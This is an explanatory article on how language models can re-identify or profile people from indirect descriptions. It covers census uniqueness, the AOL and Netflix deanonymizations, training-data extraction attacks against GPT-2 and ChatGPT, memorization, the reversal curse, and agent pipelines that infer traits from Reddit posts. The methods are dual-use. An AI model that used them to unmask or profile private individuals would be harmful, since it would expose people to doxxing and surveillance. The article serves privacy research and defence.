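# Re-identification of private individuals by language models from indirect descriptions

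## Why a description without a name can identify someone

Re-identification, or deanonymization, means working out which person a record or text without a name belongs to. Researchers have done this since the 1990s with hospital files, search logs and film ratings. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add to the usable material because they can process ordinary prose, in which people often reveal small facts about themselves.

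Suppose a forum user posts under a made-up name and, over a few months, makes four harmless remarks: they live in a certain city of 500,000 people, work as an optician, are in their early thirties and sing in a choir. The anonymity set is the group of people who fit everything known so far. It starts as the city's 500,000 residents. If one resident in 2,000 is an optician, it shrinks to 250 people. If one in ten of those is in the right age band, 25 remain, and if one in fifty of those sings in a choir, the estimate falls to 0.5.

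The figure of half a person is the expected number of residents who fit a description picked at random. This description belongs to a real resident, so at least one person fits it, and 0.5 is roughly the expected number of others who do. The chance that nobody else in the city fits is then about 61%.

The sum also assumes that the traits are independent, so that opticians are as likely as anyone else to be 32 or to sing. If the user were a music teacher instead, and half of all music teachers sang in choirs, the last step would leave about 12 people, more than the sum predicts. Correlation can also shrink the set. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, gives the example of a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community, where the 1990 census found fewer than 12 residents under 65. Being 50 is common almost anywhere else, but there it would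 narrow the set to fewer than 12 people. She concluded that one has to count the combinations in the whole population, because the frequencies of single traits do not predict them.

Researchers often do this arithmetic in bits. One bit of information halves the anonymity set, so a trait shared by one person in *n* provides log₂ *n* bits, and the bits from independent traits add up. The optician's job provides about 11 bits, the age band 3.3 and the choir 5.6. The total is about 20 bits, and it takes about 19 to pick one person out of 500,000.

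Singling out one person on Earth takes about 33 bits of information. The digital-rights group EFF calculated that figure from a 2007 world population of 6.6 billion, rounding up, and it still holds at eight billion. In EFF's example, a birthday gives 8.5 bits. A ZIP code gives more information when fewer people live there, with 18 bits for one with 21,733 residents and nearly 24 for one with 452. The birthday and the smaller ZIP code together give 32.3 bits, which might leave a couple of people who match.

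A direct identifier is a detail that points to one person by itself, such as a name, an email address or a passport number. The job, the age band and the choir are quasi-identifiers, details that many people share but that help single one out in combination. The forum user has a pseudonymous account, which is kept under a lasting made-up name that is not publicly tied to its owner. Because the name lasts, readers can link the four remarks to the same person.

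An attack on such an account can have four outcomes, and a method that is good at one may be useless for another. The attacker may guess a trait (this writer works in health care), link two accounts (the same person writes on both forums), match a text to a pseudonym (a certain pseudonymous blogger wrote this unsigned text), or name a real person, which is the only outcome that is re-identification.

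### Three fields in a hospital record

In the 1990s, the Massachusetts agency that buys health insurance for state employees held medical records on about 135,000 employees and family members. It believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the governor lived, for twenty dollars. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. The medical records also included birth date, sex and ZIP code, so his could be matched to his name.

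The case shaped American health-privacy rules, but Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, calls the match only "purportedly achieved" through the voter list. The list leaves out everyone who has not registered, so a man who is the only match among Cambridge's 54,805 voters may not be the only match in the city.

Sweeney estimated from 1990 census summaries that 87% of Americans were likely to have a unique combination of sex, full birth date and five-digit ZIP code. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. The ZIP code combination is so often unique because there are far more possible combinations than people. In Cambridge, for example, five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birth dates give 365,000 possible combinations.

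Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, recalculated the earlier estimate that 87% of the population is unique and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap, but he suspected the 1990 data, which offered ZIP-code figures only from a sample with ages in five-year bands. His 63% is safer to use than the better-known 87% because he published his method in enough detail for others to repeat it. Both figures are a majority of the population. People who are not unique often still belong to a very small group. When the county was known instead of the ZIP code, 44% of the population were in groups of five or fewer.

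Sweeney's remedy was to make the groups bigger. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values appears in at least *k* rows. The data holder achieves this by making the values less precise, such as by reducing birth dates to years and dropping the last digit of ZIP codes. In Golle's figures, giving the year of birth instead of the full date cuts the share of people who are unique within their ZIP code from 63% to 0.2%, and the median person under 50 is then in a group of about 200.

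*k*-anonymity hides which row belongs to whom, but the table can still reveal private information about someone in it. In Sweeney's example table for *k* = 2, two rows describe black women born in 1965 in the same area, and both list hypertension. Anyone who knows that a neighbour of that description is in the table learns her diagnosis without picking out her row. The method also assumes that the data holder can tell in advance which columns an outsider might match against other data. Sweeney states this assumption openly and concedes that a data holder can get it wrong.

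Putting a name to a unique description also requires a second list that has names on it and includes the person. Sweeney tested this on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put profiles with their DNA data online. According to Schneier (2013) in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, about 579 of 1,130 profiles gave ZIP code, birth date and sex, and Sweeney's team put names to 241 of them using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of the names, if nicknames counted as correct. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's group, gives the accuracy as 84 to 97%.

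That percentage is the attack's precision, the share of the names given that are correct. Recall is the share of findable people the attacker correctly identifies. If all 579 were findable, recall was about 40%. The team abstained on the other 338, meaning it named nobody. An attacker who never abstains will find more people but also match more records to the wrong people, so a recall figure means little without the precision figure.

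### Search logs and film ratings

Hospital tables have a few columns that an outsider could match to other records, but the two best-known cases of the following decade involved data without such a small, clear set of columns.

Around 31 July 2006, AOL, then a large American internet company, posted three months of its users' searches on a research site. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) counts 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but each account kept the same number throughout, so anyone could read one account's searches in order. AOL took the files down about a week later, but other sites already had copies.

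In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, New York Times reporters Barbaro and Zeller (2006) describe tracing a numbered search log to a person. The searches included landscapers in a particular town, several people with the same surname, and homes sold in a named subdivision. The searcher, a 62-year-old woman, confirmed that the queries were hers. Anyone who used the same log to guess her health would have been misled, because she had looked up symptoms and conditions on behalf of friends.

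The Netflix case was more systematic. In October 2006 the company, then a DVD rental service, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names, and it assured the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably could not pick themselves out reliably. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed otherwise. Their attack begins with a few films that the target is known to have seen, with rough ratings and dates, and goes like this:

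1. Compare the known films with every record in the release. A record earns points for each film it shares, and more points the closer the rating and the date.
2. Weight the points by rarity. Each film counts for 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.
3. Take the two highest totals and measure the distance between them in standard deviations of all the scores.
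4. If the leader is more than 1.5 standard deviations ahead, report it as the match. Otherwise answer that there is no match.

The last step of the attack is a rule for when to report no match. This is necessary because Netflix had published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the target might not be among them. To test this rule, the two researchers deleted a target's record and ran the program again, and with high probability it reported no match.

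For the main test they drew a few ratings from a subscriber's own record, blurred them and counted how often the program led back to that record. Eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, with dates up to 14 days off, singled out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates good to three days were enough for 68%. Finding one record among 480,189 takes 19 bits, and for the remaining 32% those two ratings still left only about three to find. (One cannot get such figures by adding up the bits for each film, since people who watch one film tend to watch certain others.)

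These were simulations. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried to link real accounts by searching the Netflix data for a few dozen users of IMDb, a site where people rate films publicly. For two of these users, the best match scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up, while for nearly all the others the gap was 2 or less. Nobody could confirm the two matches, but gaps that large are very hard to attribute to chance. In the terms used above, this is linking two accounts, and it names a real person only if the IMDb user posts under a real name.

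Coarsening does not help much with data like these, because there are thousands of columns and almost all are empty for any one subscriber. Any film can serve as a quasi-identifier if the attacker happens to know about it. A decade later, a retrospective by the same two researchers, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, listed successful attacks on location traces, credit-card records, browsing histories and writing style.

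### Why free text stayed fairly safe

Despite these attacks, people kept posting online under pseudonyms, and hardly anyone unmasked them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the attacks requiring either structured data that a program could match or a great deal of work by a skilled investigator.

The Netflix program needs a film, a rating and a date in the same form in both datasets, and forum posts don't have that structure. The optician may never write the word "optician" and only complain about a customer who sat on a new pair of varifocals. A human reader can infer the job at once, but to identify the writer, that reader has to go through hundreds of posts, keep notes, guess which public lists might contain the person and then check them. Two reporters could do that for one AOL account, but not for all 657,426. *From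 Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same point about anonymised records in general: re-identification was always possible, but the effort it took kept the records safe.

Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the idea that a collection of facts can stay private, even when each fact is public, as long as the facts are hard to collect. The phrase comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision (available on FindLaw) about whether the FBI had to give a journalist its criminal-history file on a private citizen. Most of the entries in such a file are public somewhere, but the Court refused disclosure because it saw a "vast difference" between records that somebody might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a single computerised summary of them.

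According to a 2013 essay from Stanford CIS, a law-school centre for the study of the internet, effort deters less committed searchers, but determined ones with the right tools still succeed. Practical obscurity therefore lasts only as long as searching takes a lot of effort, and language models reduce that effort. Lermen and colleagues report model-based methods that far outperform the Netflix technique on raw text, and Ko and colleagues have rerun both the Netflix and the AOL cases with agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search over several steps.

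A model can identify a person from a text or a picture by several routes, which call for different defences. The most direct is memory, since a model whose training data covered the person may recall the name without a search. A model can also infer a profession from a detail such as varifocals, which reduces the number of people who fit the description without naming anyone. It can compare one account with a pool of others, applying Narayanan and Shmatikov's approach to prose. With a search engine, an agent can look for candidates on the open web instead of relying on a ready-made pool. Spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases can identify a writer who reveals no facts. A model may also be able to work out where a photograph was taken, even if it shows only an ordinary street.

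## Naming people from what a model remembers

A language model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall without a search. The term comes from the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Memorization is a narrower term for the storage of specific content from the training data in those weights, such as one person's phone number.

Personal details get into the weights because of how training works. The model processes text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make the real next token more probable, by minimising

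−∑ log f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where f_θ is the probability that the model gave to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. The formula treats all text alike. If a web page gives a man's name followed by his phone number, a model that produces the right digits after the name gets a lower total than one that produces merely plausible digits.

A model is most likely to reproduce a stored detail when the prompt resembles the text that preceded that detail in training. Researchers have tested for stored details by having models reproduce passages from the training data, fill in a detail removed from a passage, and name a person from a description. A model that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at the others.

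### Reproducing training text

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had memorized many passages from its training data. Many researchers at the time assumed that large models memorized very little, and on average GPT-2 predicted its training text only about 10% better than text it had never processed. Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large number of passages, then compared the probability it gave each one with a second measure of predictability, such as one from a smaller model or a file-compression program. If a passage was far more predictable to GPT-2 than by the second measure, it had probably come from the training data.

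Researchers selected 1,800 passages of a language model's output, and OpenAI checked them against the model's training data. A third of them, 604, were copied from that data. Of the copied passages, 46 contained names of individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. Some of the copied material had since disappeared from the web pages it came from.

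This attack collected whatever text the model produced and did not look for any particular person. It exposed people's details but did not put a name to an anonymous record. The output could also be wrong about people. In one case, GPT-2 generated an article about a real murder and attributed the crime to someone who had died in an unrelated nightclub shooting.

One document in the training data listed many Reddit links, each a different number of times, which let researchers measure the effect of repetition. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced half of the links, and the smallest reproduced none. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on about 12 passes through its data, so 33 appearances meant roughly 400 exposures. The wording of the prompt also affected how much GPT-2 reproduced. It produced 25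 correct digits of pi when given only the first digits, and 799 when the prompt also named pi.

Later studies confirmed the pattern. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists repeated text, larger models and longer prompts among the factors that increase measured memorization. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They gave each model the text that came just before the detail in the original document. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, completed about 13 of the details exactly (2.7%), and the model with 6.9 billion parameters completed about 66 (13.6%).

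The further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant makes memorized text less likely to appear in ordinary use, but doesn't remove it from the weights. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from open and commercial models, and found a way to make ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate.

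### Filling in a missing detail

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), by Lukas and colleagues, distinguishes three attacks by what the attacker already has. An attacker with no knowledge of the training data can only generate text and look for personal details in it, which the paper calls extraction. An attacker who has a passage with a detail masked, such as a court record without the defendant's name, can try to reconstruct the detail. If the attacker also has a list of possible answers, the task becomes inference, and the model only has to rank them. The list makes the task much easier, because choosing among 100 names takes less than 7 bits of information, while singling out one person on Earth takes about 33.

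A correct answer does not prove that the model memorized the detail, because the surrounding passage may reveal it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this in 32 languages on the multilingual mGPT models. Given the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number in the training data, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the addresses and 0.23% of the numbers.

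Even these successes were mostly pattern completion. On average, 90% of an email address was already in the prompt when the model got it right, against 50% when it got it wrong. Many work addresses consist of a first name, a surname and an employer's domain, so anyone who has those can guess the address. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When less than half of an email address was in the prompt, the success rate was close to zero. Given little more than the owner's name, the model produced the right address in 0.06% of attempts.

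The same objection may apply to some of the 13.6% that Subramani and colleagues measured, because the details they studied also included email addresses. The mGPT results do not transfer directly to the much larger models of 2026, because larger models memorize more. But they do show that a leakage figure means little unless the researchers have checked how much the prompt revealed.

### What models recall about ordinary people

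A model can hold facts about a person without having stored any passage word for word. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) measures this by comparing the score a model gives a true fact after a person's name with the scores it gives false ones. It subtracts the score the same fact gets after the words "this person", so that answers don't get credit just for being common. Across 200 people and 15 models, recall rose with the person's web presence and with model size.

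People who appear rarely in the training data are harder for a model to recall because each mention changes the weights only slightly, and the same weights also store information about everyone else. Thousands of texts describe a famous footballer's career in different words, so many different prompts will lead to it, while an optician may appear on only one staff page. Staufer notes that models tend to group rarely mentioned people together, which makes their individual details hard to recover, and that they may invent details when a prompt contains little information.

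In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted this test for commercial models. They first compared eight models' answers about 100 famous people with their answers about 100 invented names, covering 50 features such as date of birth, occupation and eye colour. Most of the models gave clearly more consistent answers for the famous people, but even then the models were unreliable on family ties and almost always wrong about net worth. Consistent answers could also be wrong. For example, many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness.

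Staufer and Morehouse then tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 303 residents of the European Union. It got 11 of the 50 features right at least 60% of the time, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. A name alone is a good clue to all of these. The researchers point out that GPT-4o also got traits right that are rare worldwide, such as blue eyes, but blue eyes are common in parts of Europe, and a surname often indicates which part a family comes from. The method also gives the model the first two letters of possible answers, including the true one, which may help it. The result is weak evidence that GPT-4o had stored anything about these particular people. Most of it could be attribute inference, or guessing a trait that the text does not state.

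### Why a model may know the fact but not the name

These tests start from a name and ask for facts, whereas re-identification starts from facts and asks for a name. A model that can answer in one direction often fails in the other. Berglund and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In their best-known test, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

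The cause is the order of the training text. Suppose a staff page has a woman's name followed by "is an optician in Leeds". Training on that sentence makes "optician" more probable after her name, but it doesn't make her name more probable after "optician in Leeds", because the model didn't have to predict her name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that if the training data contains a relation in only one direction, the weights for the reverse relation stay at zero.

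*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models trained on facts in both orders did about equally well in both directions, so the failure to reverse a fact learned in one order is not due to a poor grasp of what the reverse relation means. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that training methods that reduce this failure work only when they make the model predict the name itself, and that the model still seems to store the two directions separately.

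This probably protects private people more than famous ones. Writers introduce a film director sometimes by name and sometimes by film, so the training data contains both orders. An ordinary employee may have only one page about them, and it usually starts with their name.

Many descriptions also fit more than one person. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid question. A model may learn that a particular woman is an optician in Leeds, but "Who is the optician in Leeds?" has no single answer because many people fit that description. No training method fixes this, because there is a right name to recall only if the description narrows the anonymity set to one person.

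*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still lists the reversal curse as a fundamental failure. It is less clear how much the curse limits reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model could suggest several names and check each against the facts it recalls about that person, which replaces one question from facts to a name with several from a name to facts. This only works if the right name is among the suggestions. Some recent reasoning models can go from a description to a name. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) found three that named 15 to 28% of the study's subjects with web search switched off. Those subjects had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The test also did not ask for facts from names, so it cannot show whether a gap between the two directions remains.

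### Wikipedia biographies and Swiss court rulings

The clearest comparison between well-known and little-known people comes from Switzerland, where courts remove names from rulings before publishing them. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to test whether language models could identify the people in these rulings. Only the court knew who they were, so it checked the plausible guesses.

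For comparison, the researchers masked only the subject's name in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies. Each model received the first 1,000 characters of each biography and could make five guesses. GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of the biographies, and GPT-3.5 for 52%. This scoring was generous, since "Max Orwell" would count as a match for George Orwell. GPT-4 scored 65% on a measure that gave more weight to the surname.

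Larger models did better, as did models trained to follow instructions. More text also helped, up to about 2,000 characters for most models. Rewording the biographies lowered the average share of matches only slightly, from 35% to 33%, for five of the better open models. The models could therefore get from the facts to the name even in unfamiliar wording, as re-identification requires, and were mostly not completing a stored passage.

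Across 7,673 court rulings, only two small models trained on legal text identified anyone, and both named the same person. Nyffenegger and colleagues tried GPT-4 on just 50 rulings, chosen because other models had made the most reasonable guesses on them. It kept answering that the person was not in the text. The researchers suggest that this may reflect OpenAI's privacy training, so the result is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have recalled.

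A smaller test helps explain the failure. The team matched seven rulings to newspaper articles by hand, which confirmed that the people in them were identifiable. No model named any of the seven from memory. When the researchers supplied relevant passages from the articles, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right in five cases and the full name in one. The model could connect a ruling to a news story it was given, but it could not recall the story from the ruling alone.

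The study is still a standard citation for the claim that the risk is low. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites its finding that well-anonymized Swiss rulings are fairly safe for now. But the study's strongest model dates from 2023 and was tested on only 50 rulings, which is too little evidence to reassure a court in 2026. Nyffenegger and colleagues themselves urged courts to repeat such checks regularly.

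The most similar later test used a different court and method. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had masked names, dates, places and other details. A small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, generated guesses for the masked details with the help of retrieved documents. Its best setting restored 15% of them when the documents were court summaries, legal reports and similar material. When the documents included the original judgments, it restored 57%.

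The second condition was a deliberate worst case because the documents contained the answers. In that condition, a version of the model trained to reason reached 57%, compared with 49% for the ordinary version. When only general material was available, reasoning raised the figure by less than one percentage point.

### Keeping personal details out of the weights

Developers can reduce memorization by removing repeated text before training. For GPT-2, OpenAI removed only duplicate documents, so a single page could still contain the same link dozens of times. Carlini and colleagues recommended finer deduplication and filters for personal information, but warned that some private data would always remain. Deduplication also leaves a fact in place when different pages state it in different words. This limits its value against re-identification, because varied wording makes a fact easy to recall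 from a description.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. A randomised training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible resulting models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε), apart from a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise to every update. The noise makes training slower and the model less accurate, especially on rare material.

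The guarantee of differential privacy covers a record, which is not the same as a person. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, ε is at most 2, and δ is about one in ten billion. One sequence can therefore change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4. Google's tests detected no memorization, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

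If someone's details appear in ten sequences, the ten factors multiply and the bound becomes exp(20), or about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The formal protection is strongest for people who appear only once, whose details models are already least likely to reproduce. Protecting each person rather than each sequence would require knowing which texts concern whom, and Carlini and colleagues point out that text collected from the web has no such labels. This problem affects even a person's contact details, which can easily appear on more than one page.

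Unlearning is an attempt to remove information from a model after training. Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the unwanted data, which is very expensive for a large model. Approximate methods change the existing weights so that the model stops producing certain content, but there is no proof that the content is gone. According to Staufer, attackers can often recover it by training the model a little more or getting around its safeguards.

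Someone also has to specify what the model should forget. A search engine can delete a link from its index, and Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links, 84% of them from private individuals. A language model has no such index. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that the equivalent request would be a set of prompts that make the model return private data. Few people could supply one, because they would first have to find out what the model can recall about them. Staufer designed his test partly to fill this gap. (Whether the weights themselves count as personal data is a separate legal question.)

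### Whether memorization deserves so much attention

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that privacy research has concentrated on the wrong problem. They call verbatim copying of the main training data "overrated", since developers now train on huge datasets and process most texts only a few times. They consider it more pressing that companies keep users' chats, agents leak files, models infer private traits, and search tools gather scattered facts. Of the 1,322 privacy papers they counted from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, about 48% concerned leaks of training data, 44% concerned the direct exposure of chats, and less than 8% concerned everything else.

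The count measures where researchers have put their effort, not where people are harmed. Mireshghallah and Li write that data seen fewer than four times during training poses no significant danger, but the paper they cite, by Carlini and colleagues, does not establish that threshold. It presents extraction as a practical threat and recovers strings that appear in only one document, though the examples it lists repeat at least ten times within that document and so don't refute the threshold. Sensitive strings also repeat more often than one might expect. Mireshghallah and Li report that one large web archive contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of them on more than one page.

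The experiments by Luo and colleagues support the claim much better, because almost all the apparent leakage disappeared when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. Mireshghallah and Li also make an exception for later training on smaller datasets. These may include users' conversations, and developers often train on them several times. *Hubble*, a project that inserts biographies and chats into training data to study memorization, gives some support for that exception. In its early experiments, even small models trained on chat histories could indirectly reveal what the speakers were like (*Hubble*, 2025).

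For re-identification, their argument holds for word-for-word copying but not for memory as a whole. Extraction mostly yields details that already have a name attached, but the Wikipedia results show that models can name a person from facts without any stored passage. The defences, deduplication and differential privacy, limit what a model retains about particular people, but it can still infer a stranger's traits from its general knowledge of jobs, places and habits.

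## Inferring age, place, job and other traits from text

A language model can infer a personal attribute from a single passing remark. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne.

The cue is the phrase "hook turn". The background knowledge is that this manoeuvre, a right turn from the left-hand lane, is particularly common in Melbourne. Since the user is describing a commute, the natural guess is that they live there. How much confidence the guess deserves depends on how well the cue separates Melbourne from everywhere else, and on how many of the forum's users live in Melbourne to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two:

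odds after the cue = odds before the cue × P(cue | Melbourne) / P(cue | elsewhere)

Suppose one user in 500 lives in Melbourne, and people there are 5,000 times as likely as others to mention waiting for a hook turn. The odds then rise from 1 to 499 to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the cue is weak, the ratio on the right is close to 1, and the guess reflects little more than the base rate, meaning how common the trait is in the population. (A model need not do this sum, but the rule shows what a good guess requires.)

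Some cues require more steps to interpret. In another of the study's examples, a 23-year-old in Switzerland mentions having to complete "RS" before university. RS is recruit school, the army's basic training, and only men have to serve, so the writer is probably a man.

### The Reddit study

Those examples are invented, but Staab and colleagues ran their main test on 520 real Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They drew the comments from 381 forums likely to contain personal details. Two people from the research team read the profiles and recorded whichever of eight traits they could work out, rating each for difficulty and for their certainty. These two readers could use a search engine for hard cases and see which forum a comment came from, while the models had only the comments and their dates.

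The researchers kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched 85.5% of them with its first guess and 95.2% with one of its first three. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, matched 51%, and the 70-billion-parameter version matched 66%.

Labelling the profiles took people 112 hours of work. GPT-4 labelled the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, which the study reports as 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The speed figure compares the total hours of human work with the running time of eight parallel requests, so GPT-4 would have been only about 30 times faster with one request at a time. The lower cost matters more because an attacker can afford to profile thousands of accounts without any particular suspicion about them.

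Much of the task required little inference. Of the 1,184 original labels, 872 had one of the two lowest difficulty ratings, meaning the text stated the answer or came close to it, for instance by mentioning "my wife". But GPT-4 also did well on harder cases. On the five traits for which the study gives a breakdown, it scored 85% where the text stated the answer and 84% where a human needed a search engine. On the hardest level it scored 69%, though that level had only 13 labels.

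### Synthetic users and profiling agents

Staab and colleagues did not release the Reddit data because it would have exposed the people in it, so nobody else could repeat the test. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues built a substitute called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 300 people, then had agents play those people in 103 discussion threads. The agents were told to let their traits show strongly but not to state them. The threads contain 7,823 comments. Forty people tried to tell 500 randomly chosen SynthPAI comments from 500 real Reddit comments and were right 51.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. GPT-4 scored 76% at inferring traits from SynthPAI, about ten points lower than on the real profiles.

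These tests gave a model all of a user's comments at once and a fixed list of traits. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that has no fixed list and splits the work among four agents. One plans, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details with evidence and a confidence score, and one resolves contradictions. AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 details per person for 250 very active Reddit users. In one example, it inferred someone's height from a worry about fitting into a small sports car.

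On SynthPAI, this division of labour raised accuracy more than a newer model did. With a single request, GPT-4 averaged 78% accuracy over the eight traits and GPT-5 averaged 80%. In AutoProfiler, GPT-4 averaged 87% and GPT-5 averaged 90%. Du and colleagues attribute the gain to the small batches, which make subtle cues easier to pick up.

The researchers also tested the models on 220 Twitter accounts belonging to public figures, academics and doctoral students, after masking names, places and similar items in the tweets. Between 82% and 91% of the inferred traits were correct, depending on the model and the group. The researchers checked the inferences about academics and students against their web pages, but used another copy of GPT-4 to judge those about public figures.

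AutoProfiler's better-known accuracy figures, 85 to 95%, measure how often GPT-4 correctly named public figures from their finished profiles. The researchers indicated to GPT-4 that the person was well known and asked for a name. As in the Wikipedia test, success depends on the model's memory of famous people, so the figures do not show that GPT-4 could name a private person from an equally good profile.

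### People who are only mentioned

A post can also reveal traits of people other than its author. The optician's sister may have no account anywhere, but a reader can learn her age, job and town from his complaints about her. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a model first lists every person in a text, then infers up to 15 kinds of detail about each one. The full dataset covers 1,712 people in 675 documents, consisting of European Court of Human Rights judgments and synthetic online posts.

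On the 295 hand-labelled documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, found about 97% of the people and got about 91% of their details right. The smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, got 51 to 56% of the details right. As in the Reddit study, many of the details were easy, and the 15 kinds include names and email addresses that the text may state directly. The harder ones require outside knowledge, such as the fact that a lawyer practising in a certain country must have a law degree.

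People who appear only in what others write cannot protect themselves by posting less. An attacker could also combine what several acquaintances have written about the same person, but the test covers one document at a time.

### How far the labels are guesses

Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. When a second reader labelled about a quarter of the data, the two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly sure of. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222, which suggests that some of its apparent errors came from doubtful labels. Even the labels both readers agreed on may be wrong, because two readers can share a wrong assumption and people sometimes lie about themselves online.

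SynthPAI offers a rough check on human labels, because its people are invented and their true traits are known. The labels matched those traits 83% of the time. Yukhymenko and colleagues then removed the labels that did not match. This left only correct labels, but it also removed the texts that misled a human and may well mislead a model too.

The Reddit score also leaves out most of the answers an attacker would collect. Eight traits for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of them. For the rest, the text usually gave the labellers too little evidence to assign a label. A model that never abstains would guess those traits too, and the study does not measure how often it would be right.

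AutoProfiler gave 98% of the details it inferred from Reddit posts a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5, so the scores hardly separate strong guesses from weak ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details and accepted every one with those scores. They had no outside facts about the users, so their check shows that the details were reasonable readings of the posts, but not that they were true.

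### Base rates and stereotypes

A model can score highly by guessing the most common answer. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models with web access only the usernames of 1,384 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, whose owners had reported their traits in a 2018 survey. GPT-4o got economic status right for 88% of the owners, and o3 got age right for 90%.

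These two results are weaker than they look. The "adult" age group covered ages 25 to 64, in a survey whose median participant was 33, and the researchers merged three middle classes into one. Answering "adult" and "middle class" for every profile might have been just as accurate, but the paper compares the models only with random guessing. Rewording the request also cut o3's accuracy on economic status from 65% to 18%.

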